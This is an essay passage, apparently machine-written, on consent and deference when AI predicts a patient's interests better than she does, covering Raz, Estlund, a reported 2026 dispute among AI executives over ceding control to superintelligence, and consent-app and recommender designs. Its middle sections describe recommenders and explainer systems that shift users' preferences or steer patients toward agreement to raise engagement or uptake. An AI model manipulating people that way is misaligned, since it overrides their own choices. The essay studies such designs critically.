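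For most decisions, no existing system can judge what is good for a patient better than she can. It would have to know how much she would mind a stiff hand or a month in bed, and so far the best way to find that out is to ask her. Accurate predictions also don't make a hospital care about her. The hospital that recommended an operation to 600 patients when it would help only 300 had a perfect predictor, and its patients needed protection from how it used the predictions.

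Still, these are reasons to distrust particular systems and hospitals. If an honest hospital had a system that accurately accounted for the patient's values as well as her scans, protecting her would give the hospital no reason to accept her refusal. Protection doesn't fully explain present practice either. As Eyal points out, patients sometimes refuse treatment that their doctors and families all think best for them, and that they themselves wanted until they changed their minds. Doctors must accept those refusals too.

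### The other six reasons

In bioethics, autonomy means acting on a plan one has chosen for oneself. Some defend it for its results, since patients cooperate better with treatment that fits their values. Others defend it because running one's own life is part of living well. Better prediction could weaken the argument from results, because a system might carry out our patient's plan better than she would. Eyal adds that making every decision oneself can be bad for people, who may agonise over the options or face pressure from relatives to choose one.

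A different defence, drawn from Kant, is that her self-government deserves respect whether or not it does her any good. A forecast of her welfare doesn't affect that. But Kant's test was whether a person could rationally consent to something, and a hospital might claim that its system can predict what she would rationally accept. To protect her actual refusal, Kant's modern followers need to say that respect requires her actual agreement.

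Self-ownership doesn't depend on predictions. If a patient's body belongs to her, a hospital can't justify operating without her consent by showing that it forecasts better, just as a burglar can't justify taking her savings by showing that he would invest them better. But self-ownership explains too little. Owners seldom have a right to be told the risks before they give permission, so self-ownership doesn't explain why doctors must disclose anything. It also doesn't explain why touching some parts of the body without consent is much worse than touching others.

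Personal integrity is a stronger reason on that last point, because it rests on people's special relation to their bodies. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin observed that if an architect ignores him he can leave the house, but "I cannot move from my body". That remains true however good the forecast is. The reason is weaker when a decision affects the body less directly. It gives the patient strong grounds to refuse surgery, but offers little support to a loan applicant or someone whose shopping records a company wants to analyse.

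Better prediction increases the need to prevent abuse. Asking for consent makes it harder to deceive, coerce or exploit people, and a system that can predict which message will persuade someone creates new opportunities for all three. But preventing abuse can't be the only reason to ask for consent. If a doctor explains a risk honestly and well but then finds that the patient has misunderstood it, the doctor should try again, even though nobody has abused the patient.

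The argument that overriding refusals would damage trust depends on how the public reacts. Today, people would probably avoid a hospital that operated on patients who had refused. If the hospital's prediction system had been right for 30 years, they might come to prefer it. Secret violations are also a problem for the argument, because an operation without consent that nobody ever discovered would still wrong the patient without damaging public trust.

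Non-domination means that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control. Patients depend on doctors who know far more than they do, and consent gives them back some control. Better prediction widens the gap in knowledge, which makes this reason for requiring consent more important. Eyal objects that consent still seems necessary where regulators watch doctors too closely for them to mistreat anyone with impunity. The same would be true of a carefully audited system. But an audit would mainly show whether the system's forecasts were accurate on average. If the hospital could overrule any refusal by producing a forecast, our patient would have no practical way to dispute the forecast about her.

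The reasons for requiring consent that hold up best when a system predicts better than the person affected are therefore those that don't depend on that person choosing well. Someone who values consent only for its results has to accept that a good enough predictor could make it unnecessary. Self-ownership, integrity and Kantian respect don't have that implication, but each must be combined with another reason to explain everything that consent now requires.

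### The case for deferring

The best-known philosophical defence of obeying someone else is the service conception, which Raz sets out in *The Problem of Authority*. It holds that an authority is legitimate if it serves the people under it. As Owens summarises it in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, you may have good reason to let others decide because you are then more likely to do what you should have done anyway.

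In *The Service Conception*, Kirby identifies three conditions in Raz's theory. The "normal justification" condition is that a person follows her own reasons better by obeying the authority than by using her own judgement. The "dependence" condition is that the authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to her. A hospital that recommends surgery to fill its operating theatres fails this condition, however accurate its system is. The third condition, independence, is especially important here because it limits what an authority may decide.

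Raz also thinks that a legitimate authority's directive should replace a person's own assessment of the reasons, not add to it. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose the system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about treatment correctly and our patient answers 70% correctly, with independent mistakes. Only the system will be right on 27% of the questions and only she will be right on 7%, so they will disagree on 34%. If she always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows it in half of their disagreements, chosen by gut feeling, she will be right only 80% of the time.

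*Epistemic Deference to AI* calls the corresponding view about belief "AI preemptionism" and rejects it. A system with an excellent record can look infallible, so users may assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. A human expert might hesitate or sound unsure about a question beyond her expertise, but the system doesn't. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained answer has nothing to check that answer against.

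The paper proposes that people should treat a system's output as one strong reason among others. They should normally defer to it, except when the question lies outside the system's validated area, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider. The last exception applies to our patient if her records don't show that she stopped taking her blood thinners. Suppose she could recognise most of the 7% of questions on which only she is right, say 5 of those 7 percentage points. If she overruled the system only on those, she would be right 95% of the time.

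This seems the better rule, although in practice it may be hard to distinguish from preemptionism, because the default is still to defer and people often can't find out what an opaque system has considered. The rule's main benefit is that people keep thinking about the question, so they don't lose the skill needed to notice a mistake.

All this concerns what she should believe. She can accept the 9% completely and still not know whether to take the risk.

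In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), the philosopher Mikhail Valdman extends the case for deference from beliefs to decisions. He argues that making one's own decisions has no great value in itself. It matters that one's life reflects one's values, and someone else might be better at achieving that. An investor who gives her savings to a fund manager doesn't usually feel that she has lost part of herself. If a system understood our patient's values and could act on them more skilfully than she could, Valdman's argument suggests that she could reasonably let it manage much more of her life than her savings.

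Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* objects that letting the better predictor decide mistakes a good life for a set of outcomes. It argues that people develop partly by struggling with decisions and learning from mistakes, so even perfect results would leave them undeveloped if someone else did the choosing. This is plausible for careers and friendships, but much less so for the dose of an anaesthetic, because few people need to develop by making mistakes about doses.

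### An expert's judgement and an operator's will

Some kinds of deference are more worrying than others. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett imagines a doctor who strongly recommends medicine X and then leaves the room. The patient reads an email on her screen revealing that she has a vendetta against him. She wants him to take X because it will harm him, and she judges Y to be best for his condition. If he still wants to defer to her expertise, he should take Y, because her expertise lies in her judgement about his health, not in what she wants.

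Garnett thinks that deferring to someone's judgement needn't reduce a person's autonomy, but that deferring to someone's will does, by which he means treating the other person's wishes as weighty reasons in themselves, whatever they are. His main example, which comes from the philosopher Thomas Hill, is a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his career because she counts her own wishes as less important than his. Garnett thinks she is under another person's rule even though nobody forces her, since she would have done the opposite if her husband had wanted it.

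A patient who accepts a system's estimate of her risk is deferring to its judgement. But if a hospital has built its own goals into a recommendation, she may be following the hospital's will while believing she is following an expert's judgement. Unlike Garnett's patient, who could at least read the email, she sees only the word "recommended", which doesn't separate the system's calculation from the hospital's goals.

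Garnett accepts that people can freely choose to have less control. A woman who has always dreamed of military service may enlist, and then spend years under orders she can't refuse. She chose that life, even though she has little autonomy within it. If our patient hands her medical decisions to a system in the same spirit, her consent may be valid, though we might still think she has given up something valuable. But Valdman's argument is about what she herself has reason to hand over, so it doesn't show that the hospital may take those decisions from her.

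### Why an expert is not a boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should have power over others because he knows better than they do. A dietician may know exactly what our patient should eat, but he has no right to walk into her kitchen and throw out the butter. Some further fact has to connect his knowledge with a right to command.

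Estlund doesn't think this further fact must always be consent. In one of his examples, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant orders a passenger, Joe, to help with the injured. Joe refuses to take orders. Estlund argues that Joe is under her authority anyway, because it is wrong to refuse it when other people need help. A hospital would have difficulty using this reasoning against patients who refuse treatment. Joe's refusal wrongs the injured passengers, but our patient's refusal mainly affects herself, so although she may be making a mistake, it is hard to see whom she wrongs.

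Raz's theory also supports the hospital less than it seems to. Even if our patient ought to follow the system's advice, that doesn't mean a surgeon may operate when she ignores it. A friend with superb judgement about men may be right that she should leave her boyfriend, and she may be foolish not to listen, but the friend still can't end the relationship for her.

Raz's independence condition also limits authority to matters on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaking system might choose spouses who made people happier than the ones they would have found, but many people would still want to choose their own. The condition explains why this preference isn't simply irrational.

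It is less clear which side of the line surgery falls on. Most patients would happily leave the dose of an anaesthetic to whoever gets it right most often. Whether to have the operation is a different question, because the answer may determine how a patient spends the rest of her life. High stakes don't settle the matter, since they make accuracy more valuable but also make the decision more personal. The condition therefore can't prove that she must have the final say. But it does show that proving the system more accurate isn't enough to give it a right to decide, even on a theory unusually favourable to authority.

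Kirby discusses whether Raz's theory needs another condition, that the person must reliably believe the authority meets the theory's other conditions. This matters for new systems because a model could predict complications better than our patient can before anyone has tested it, and at that point she would have no good reason to follow it. With the extra condition, the system would have authority over her only once she could reliably tell that it met the other conditions.

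### Predicting consent when nobody can ask

A forecast that someone would agree is most useful when she can't be asked. Doctors who treat an unconscious accident victim often say they have her "presumed consent". Eyal separates two meanings of this phrase. It might mean that she has presumably already agreed, which is usually false, since not carrying a card that forbids treatment isn't a way of agreeing to it. Or it might mean that she would presumably agree if she could decide. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and it is much easier to defend.

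David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) explains why an agreement nobody made can matter by splitting autonomy into two values. Sovereignty means having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation means that what happens in one's life fits one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't serve sovereignty, because the person hasn't said anything, but it can serve non-alienation, because treating a patient as she would have wanted keeps her life in line with her commitments. When she is unconscious and the decision can't wait, non-alienation is the only one of the two values her doctors can still protect.

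Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to assist relatives who make decisions for an incapacitated patient. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about the treatment they would want in various conditions, and finding out how their answers varied with characteristics such as age and religion. A computer could then estimate what the patient would most likely choose. Relatives often guess wrong about this. In a review of earlier studies, Rid and Wendler also found that at least a third of the people who made such decisions for others suffered emotionally as a result.

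The philosopher Stephen John objected that respecting someone's autonomy means responding to her own reasons, while a predictor uses only information about the groups she belongs to. Sharadin raised a related worry about relying on statistics alone. Courts don't normally convict a man only because most people in a crowd he was part of committed the crime, even if that makes his guilt likely. Similarly, the fact that 80% of religious women in their seventies refuse a ventilator seems to be the wrong kind of evidence about one of them.

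These objections have some force, but the comparison with courts is weaker than it looks. A court that lacks good evidence can acquit, but a doctor with an unconscious patient has no such default, because leaving the patient untreated is also a decision about her life. If she left no instructions and her family doesn't know what she wanted, statistics about similar people are better evidence of her wishes than her doctor's habits. Evidence about her in particular should override the statistics as soon as someone produces it. If she will probably wake up tomorrow and the decision can wait, the doctors should wait and ask her.

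### Predicting consent when she is awake

None of this applies to a patient who can answer. Suppose a hospital stops asking patients for consent to surgery when a well-calibrated system puts their chance of agreeing at 95%. For every 1,000 such patients, it will operate on about 50 who would have refused. A cut-off of 99% would reduce this to 10, and an even better system might reduce it to one.

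The 950 who would have said yes are the more difficult cases. They get the operation they would have chosen, so they have no complaint on the grounds of Enoch's non-alienation, but they have lost the final say. People sometimes accept this in small matters. Someone may take milk from a close friend's fridge because she knows the friend wouldn't mind. Their shared understanding serves as a standing permission, much as holding out an arm gives a nurse permission to use a needle, but no such convention covers abdominal surgery.

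Even a perfect predictor wouldn't justify replacing a patient's consent with a forecast. If the hospital knew that she would agree, asking her would take a few minutes and get the same result. Outside emergencies, a hospital has little reason not to ask unless it wants to avoid hearing some of the answers.

The case for overruling someone is stronger when their refusal is based on a mistake. Eyal describes a patient who refuses safe, beneficial and urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to convince him. His refusal isn't an informed decision, so it is hard to say that forcing him would violate an autonomous choice. Yet under present medical practice, doctors may not strap him to the bed and operate. Some philosophers disagree. Julian Savulescu, for example, distinguishes in similar cases between what a patient merely desires and what he rationally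 desires.

Predictive systems could let people use that argument far more often. Hospitals might regularly forecast that a patient would be 90% likely to agree if she understood the facts properly. But, as Dougherty's case of the refugee suggested, a refusal can count even when the patient understands too little to consent. When she refuses surgery, she only uses a right she already has to keep the surgeon out of her body. This fits well with self-ownership and integrity, and also with Enoch's idea of sovereignty, since someone can have the final say over a matter and still be wrong about it. But Eyal points out that we can't work out from sovereignty alone which matters a person should have the final say over.

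A hospital can also use its forecast to seek consent. If the system predicts that our patient would agree once she understood the facts, she has probably misunderstood something, and her surgeon can try to correct it. If she then agrees, he has her actual consent.

### Being glad afterwards

The forecast that our patient will be glad may seem harder to dismiss because it appears to reflect her own view of her interests a year from now, rather than the hospital's view.

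Defenders of nudges often say that an intervention helps people if it makes them better off by their own judgement. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein point out in *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019) that this standard can fail to settle whether an intervention helps when the intervention changes people's judgement, since they may end up endorsing whichever outcome they get.

Suppose 100 patients refuse an operation. If the hospital operated anyway, 90 would later be glad it had, and if it accepted their refusals, 88 would later be glad of that. A hospital that operated and then surveyed the patients might conclude that it had been right to ignore their refusals, but it would have found almost as much support if it had respected them. The hospital couldn't tell from either survey alone which policy was better. Comparing the two wouldn't settle it either, because the two sets of answers may reflect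 different values.

People can come to be glad of what happened to them for many reasons. Some recover and get back what they always wanted. Others adapt, as the dialysis patients did, or come to care about different things, as Paul's earlier work on transformative experience describes. Some may be glad because it is uncomfortable to keep believing that a permanent change was a mistake. If a hospital gave every patient a drug that made her content with whatever had happened, its approval rate would be 100%.

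Later approval counts for more when it rests on values the patient already has. Suppose our patient is terrified of anaesthetics but wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up. A forecast that she will be glad she had the operation because she will see them grow up is relevant to her now, and her surgeon should tell her about it. If it changes her mind, she can consent. If she understands it and still refuses, the forecast does not justify overriding her refusal.

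Eyal notes that a patient with capacity can refuse an intervention even if she has repeatedly agreed to it in the past. This is a difficulty for treating her future approval as consent, because if her actual past agreement can't outweigh her refusal today, it is hard to see how a prediction that she will later approve could.

### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of this question, whether humanity should hand decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give superintelligent systems authority. The report also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical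 cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

As Mills describes the reasoning, people who refused to give control to a system that had proved better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters would be acting irrationally, and perhaps unethically. This is Plato's argument about the patient, applied to humanity as a whole. It relies on protection, the reason for consent that better prediction weakens most. Supporters compare the case to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the statistics show that they are safer, but the comparison is of limited help because a bad driver kills other people. That gives grounds for restricting her that don't apply to someone who refuses her own operation. Amodei's remark about staying in charge despite worse decisions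 is close to Raz's independence condition.

Rival executives rejected any such handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

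Amodei replied the day Axios published its report, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought Axios had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He thought more automation was clearly desirable in many of these cases, but said that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI on its own. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’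 free will to AI* (2026) that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and completing a task works well when a person sets the goal. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't steer, but she still chooses the destination. The distinction works less well when the task includes choosing the goal. "Treat this patient" could mean performing an operation she has agreed to, or deciding whether she should have one. Separate tasks can also add up to governing. If one system ranks a hospital's waiting list, another decides which treatments doctors see and a third writes the advice, nobody has voted to let AI govern the hospital, but its staff may have few decisions left to make.

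Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a concrete proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. AI companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

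Both companies are building these systems and competing for the same customers, so their statements are weak evidence of what either would do. Their stated positions are also closer than they appear from the quarrel, since both say people should remain in control and both are automating more work.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) thinks the executives are all ignoring an earlier decision, which is whether to build such a technology at all. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with that question, and that nobody has asked the public. He is confident that people would vote against building it, but his prediction can't replace a vote, just as a hospital's forecast can't replace a patient's answer. His complaint that the public hasn't been asked stands whichever way the vote would go.

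Some people in the industry seem to regard it as settled that AI will sideline humans. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't the future he preferred, but that he couldn't see any other once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus" and says he despises it. As The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He argues that they have overestimated how fast AI will displace people, but concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones. If Ball has described the attitude correctly, it is much closer to what Ji calls drifting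 than to consent. Similarly, a patient who signs a consent form because she thinks the operation will happen regardless hasn't given the surgeon permission, even if he correctly predicted that she would sign.

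## Designing systems that inform without steering

A hospital that leaves the decision to our patient still has to decide what to do with its predictions. If it hides them, she knows only the 2% average. If it uses them to pick each message she sees, it may end up choosing for her. Designers have proposed several ways to share a forecast without taking over the decision, and the oldest doesn't need AI.

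### Decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that states the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out which benefits and harms matter most to her. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* stresses that aids supplement a conversation with a clinician and don't replace it.

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. Patients who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than patients who had usual care, which could mean general information or none. They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks (risk ratio 1.94, 95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.34), and 28% less likely to leave the decision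 to the clinician. Using an aid during the consultation lengthened it by only a minute and a half.

Some of the trials also tested whether people chose the option that fitted their own informed values. Patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so. If 40 in 100 patients do so after usual care, about 70 would with an aid. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result because just 21 of the 209 studies measured it.

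Measuring how well patients' choices match their stated values is a much better way to judge a decision aid than counting how many patients agree to treatment, because a refusal counts as a success if it fits what the patient cares about. But this measure takes her stated values as given, even though the aid helped her to state them. An aid that first persuaded patients to care most about walking without a stick, and then showed them that surgery was the best way to achieve this, would score very well.

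The aids made no measurable difference to regret, but regret is an imperfect measure of how carefully people chose, because it also depends on luck and some people are content with careless choices. Aids may also do less for people who are already well informed. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* discusses women with a high inherited risk of cancer, many of whom had already had genetic counselling. Two studies of such women found that aids had no significant effect on how they perceived their risk.

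*Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* reports that aids improved patients' expectations more when they gave probabilities in numbers than in words. Our patient's aid should therefore tell her that 9 in 100 people like her have a complication and 91 don't, and avoid phrases such as "a raised risk".

Software can show her the 9%, but a hospital can also use it to show each patient whatever is most likely to make that patient agree. A printed leaflet can't do either, because it shows every patient the same figures.

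### A language model that explains

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose giving part of the consent process to a language model. The patient first discusses her goals with her doctor. She then asks a consent app her questions at home, for as long as she likes. The app writes a report on the conversation, flagging anything she seems to have misunderstood and any sign that she isn't choosing freely. The doctor reads the report, talks through the gaps with her and asks for her consent.

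The argument for the app rests on what Wilkinson and Levy call "scaffolded autonomy". People buying a house usually consult websites, relatives and a lawyer as well as the estate agent, and the decision is still their own. On this view, outside help is part of what makes a decision autonomous. The app also has practical advantages that don't depend on this theory. Patients often don't ask questions they consider trivial because they don't want to waste the doctor's time, and they have little time to ask. In a survey of 550 British surgeons cited in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), 49% finished their consent discussions in ten minutes or less.

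Allen and colleagues support their theory with the finding that people rate their own understanding of a subject more highly when they believe that experts understand it and that they can consult those experts. A patient with a knowledgeable app on her phone may therefore feel well informed even if she has asked it very little. So in the last phase, her doctor should ask her to explain the operation in her own words.

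They also argue that she needn't check everything the app tells her, because experienced users of a technology develop a sense of when something looks wrong, much as people notice when a memory seems hazy. This is plausible for a surgeon who reads the app's reports every week. But most patients have a particular operation only once, so they don't get the practice needed to develop that sense.

The proposal becomes riskier when the app adapts to each patient. Allen and colleagues suggest that it could learn whether she follows numbers or stories better and build a profile of how she makes decisions. The profile could help her understand the 9%, but the hospital could also learn from it whether numbers or stories are more likely to get her to agree.

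*Is Consent-GPT valid?* tested how the public would judge consent obtained by an app. 376 people in Britain read a conversation in which a patient called Robin asks about having a diseased gallbladder removed and then signs the consent form. Everyone read the same transcript, written by GPT-4, but some participants believed that Robin was talking to the surgeon, some to a junior doctor and some to an app called Consent-GPT. In all three versions, the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating. About 88% of the app group agreed that the consent was valid, compared with 96% of the junior doctor group and 98% of the surgeon group.

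The difference was larger when participants imagined themselves as Robin. About 60% would have been satisfied with the app and 97% with the surgeon, even though the app group had read that Robin could ask questions for two weeks, while the doctors gave Robin ten minutes on the morning of the operation. Many people evidently value talking to a doctor enough to accept a rushed conversation.

Participants cared even more about disclosure. When Robin had a complication that nobody had mentioned, the typical participant thought Robin would be justified in suing, whoever had done the explaining (median ratings of 71 to 81 out of 100). The medians were between 10 and 20 when Robin had heard about the complication beforehand. These are reactions to a story, and a majority can be wrong about what makes consent valid. The experiment also didn't test whether real patients understand more with an app.

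### Who controls the explainer

The story of Robin leaves out who pays for the app. If the hospital pays for it and earns money from each operation, an app that explains surgery well could become a way to sell operations, and the patient would probably not notice the change.

One remedy is a separate explainer, perhaps from a patients' organisation that earns nothing from the patient's decision. It would need the hospital's 9% forecast and its record of how patients fared after following its recommendations. Without these, it could only repeat the hospital's advice. It shouldn't receive the hospital's predictions of how she will react. Independence from the hospital isn't enough, since an insurer's explainer might steer her toward refusing.

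Another remedy is to give her two advocates, one arguing for the operation and one against. AI researchers have proposed similar debates for supervising AI systems, and *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes them as an affordable form of oversight.

A second advocate might help. Suppose the hospital that recommended surgery to 600 patients, of whom 300 would benefit, has a rival who wants patients to refuse. The rival has the same information and may reveal only true facts. It tells two of the 300 that they will benefit. Each of the other 598 now has a slightly less than 50% chance of benefiting, so they all refuse. The hospital can respond by telling two of the patients who wouldn't benefit that the operation won't help them. That brings the chance for the remaining 596 back to 50%, and they accept again. Each side can keep gaining by revealing a little more,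 until every patient knows whether the operation would help her.

That result depends on patients reasoning perfectly and listening to every reply. If they stopped after the rival's first move, 298 of them would miss an operation that would have helped. Real advocates could also compete with moving stories instead of facts. Giving both sides equal time can make a one-sided question look evenly balanced. Two advocates that run on the same model will also probably share its mistakes.

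### Limiting how far a system may change people

Another approach limits the system's effect on the person instead of changing the explanation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply this to recommenders, the software that chooses what people watch or read. They propose that, before releasing a new recommender, designers estimate how it would change users' preferences, judge whether those changes are acceptable, and train it to avoid the ones that aren't.

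First, the designers train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people chose. The model learns to infer a user's preferences from her past choices and to predict how those preferences will change. The designers can then test the new recommender on simulated users before any real person uses it.

The second step needs a standard of comparison. The researchers don't try to define a good change. They pick some changes that they consider fairly safe, and measure how far the recommender departs from them:

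Departure = Σₜ (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ)

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ is her preferences at that time, and sₜ is the preferences she would have had after a safe change. All three are lists of numbers, and multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. The departure is large if she now enjoys things she would otherwise have disliked.

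In the third step, the recommender is penalized for such departures during training. The researchers tested this on simulated users. Some of the tastes these users could have made them more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged. The table shows the average value of the users' choices, measured by three versions of their preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
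|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender was the most successful by the usual measure, but it did so by moving users towards tastes that were easy to satisfy. The items users ended up picking were worthless by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30%, and a company that depends on engagement would be reluctant to give up that much.

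These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers scored the first recommender with their learned model, its total across the three columns was 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, so the score left out part of the harm. The penalised recommender still scored well above the unpenalised one under the learned model. But the researchers deliberately built a setting in which a recommender did better by changing people, so the experiment doesn't show how often real recommenders do this.

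### Changed compared with what?

The penalty's effect depends largely on which changes in preference count as safe. If the standard is the user's original preferences, the penalty gives the system an incentive to keep them from changing. Carroll and colleagues consider this too crude, since people's tastes develop anyway. They would like to know how her preferences would develop if she could see everything available and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe that, so they use random recommendations as a substitute.

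Random recommendations aren't neutral, however. If most of a website's videos are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry too. A random baseline hardly makes sense in medicine, because a surgeon can't discover our patient's natural preferences by telling her random facts about surgery. Her views before the consultation are no better as a standard. She may have favoured the operation because she hadn't heard about the 9%, and a system penalised for changing her mind would have an incentive not to tell her.

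A better standard would be what the patient would decide after a balanced consultation. But someone has to decide what counts as balanced, and if the hospital decides, it can build its own preferences into the standard.

A related proposal changes what the system gets credit for. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 patients would consent after a balanced consultation, and steering raised that to 95. If the system gets credit only for the 60 who would have consented anyway, it gains nothing by steering the other 35. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes two methods of this kind. Everitt and colleagues have the recommender serve the preferences a user would have had if she had never used it. Farquhar and colleagues identify how the system could reach its goal by changing her preferences, and stop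 it from using such changes as a means to that goal.

This removes the reason to steer, but the system can still change people by accident. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that looked only one step ahead moved users without planning to change them, in the same direction as the recommender that planned ahead but less far. The method also doesn't reward the system for honest persuasion, such as when our patient refuses because she thinks the operation will remove a healthy kidney, then agrees once the system corrects her. The hospital would have to reward the system separately for what patients understand, whatever they then decide.

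### Changes people would accept

Ashton and Franklin object that all these methods overlook what people want to become. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, and one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. Ashton and Franklin call such attitudes meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences. A system that gradually got him to enjoy mushrooms would change him more than one that left him alone, but he would welcome the change.

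People also care how a change comes about. Our patient may want to be less afraid of anaesthetics. She might be glad to lose her fear by meeting the anaesthetist, but object if a system gradually reduced it with carefully chosen stories. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation will change a user and ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content before they watch. The system could also show the user its estimate of her preferences, so that she can correct it.

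Of the proposals discussed so far, this one comes closest to informed consent in medicine. However, it relies on accurate forecasts of how each message will affect the person receiving it, and hardly anyone would read a request before every video. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could first change someone's meta-preferences and then get their permission for everything else, though they don't know how easy that would be. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary likes and dislikes, but a serious illness can change them, so patients may be especially open to this kind of influence.

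Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar distinction between "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, and "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. A smoker might tell an app to use any honest message that will keep her from smoking. The app would then choose messages by their predicted effect, but she would have chosen the goal. This seems acceptable as long as she can cancel the arrangement. It is harder to judge when she wants to cancel because she wants a cigarette. A short waiting period that she agreed to in advance might be reasonable for an app, but it would not suit surgery, where doctors must accept a patient's refusal even if she consented the day before.

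### Questions in place of answers

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that people need help with increasingly complicated choices, but that if a system frames all those choices for them, their priorities are no longer their own. He calls this "autocomplete for life" and proposes that AI help people think by asking them questions, as Socrates did.

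He is especially worried about personalised nudges. People who all see the same warning on a bottle of sugary drink can discuss whether it belongs there, but if each sees a different message, they have nothing in common to object to. He also notes that some researchers found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished. Nudges may therefore be a weaker threat than he fears, although that research covered traditional nudges, not systems that adapt to each person.

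Koralus argues that a good question can change someone's mind while leaving the conclusion their own. Suppose a woman believes that looking at her watch tells her the time. Someone asks whether she would know it was noon if she happened to look at her watch at noon, but it had stopped at twelve. If she decides she wouldn't, the conclusion is hers even if a machine thought of the question, because she judged the answer herself. Koralus thinks people aim for judgements that would survive a suitable range of questions, and that a system respects their autonomy if it helps them reach such judgements.

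For our patient, the app might ask what she most needs to be able to do in a year's time, or whether a complication would trouble her more than another year of pain. Her answers would help her weigh the 9%, which no forecast can do for her. But a question such as "Have you thought about how your grandchildren would feel if you got worse?" can push her as hard as a statement. Koralus recognises this, giving the example of a food delivery service that asks a hurried customer whether she has seen what is most popular nearby. He requires the system to seek the truth, and he expects truth-seeking communities to work out over time which questions are worth asking. Until they have done so for a particular operation, whoever writes the app's questions has a good deal of influence over the answer.

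Questions also take time. Koralus accepts that asking them without limit leads to "decision paralysis", and says people need surroundings in which quick decisions are usually good, just as someone with a well-stocked fridge can eat whatever she finds there. A patient with a burst appendix needs a clear recommendation and a chance to refuse it. Others have time to reflect but don't want to. Sharma and colleagues found that users of Claude mostly asked for verdicts, and it is sensible for a patient to ask her surgeon what he would do. A system that answers her only with more questions imposes a way of deciding on her. It would be better to answer her, explain what the answer depends on, and then offer the questions.

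### Testing assistants

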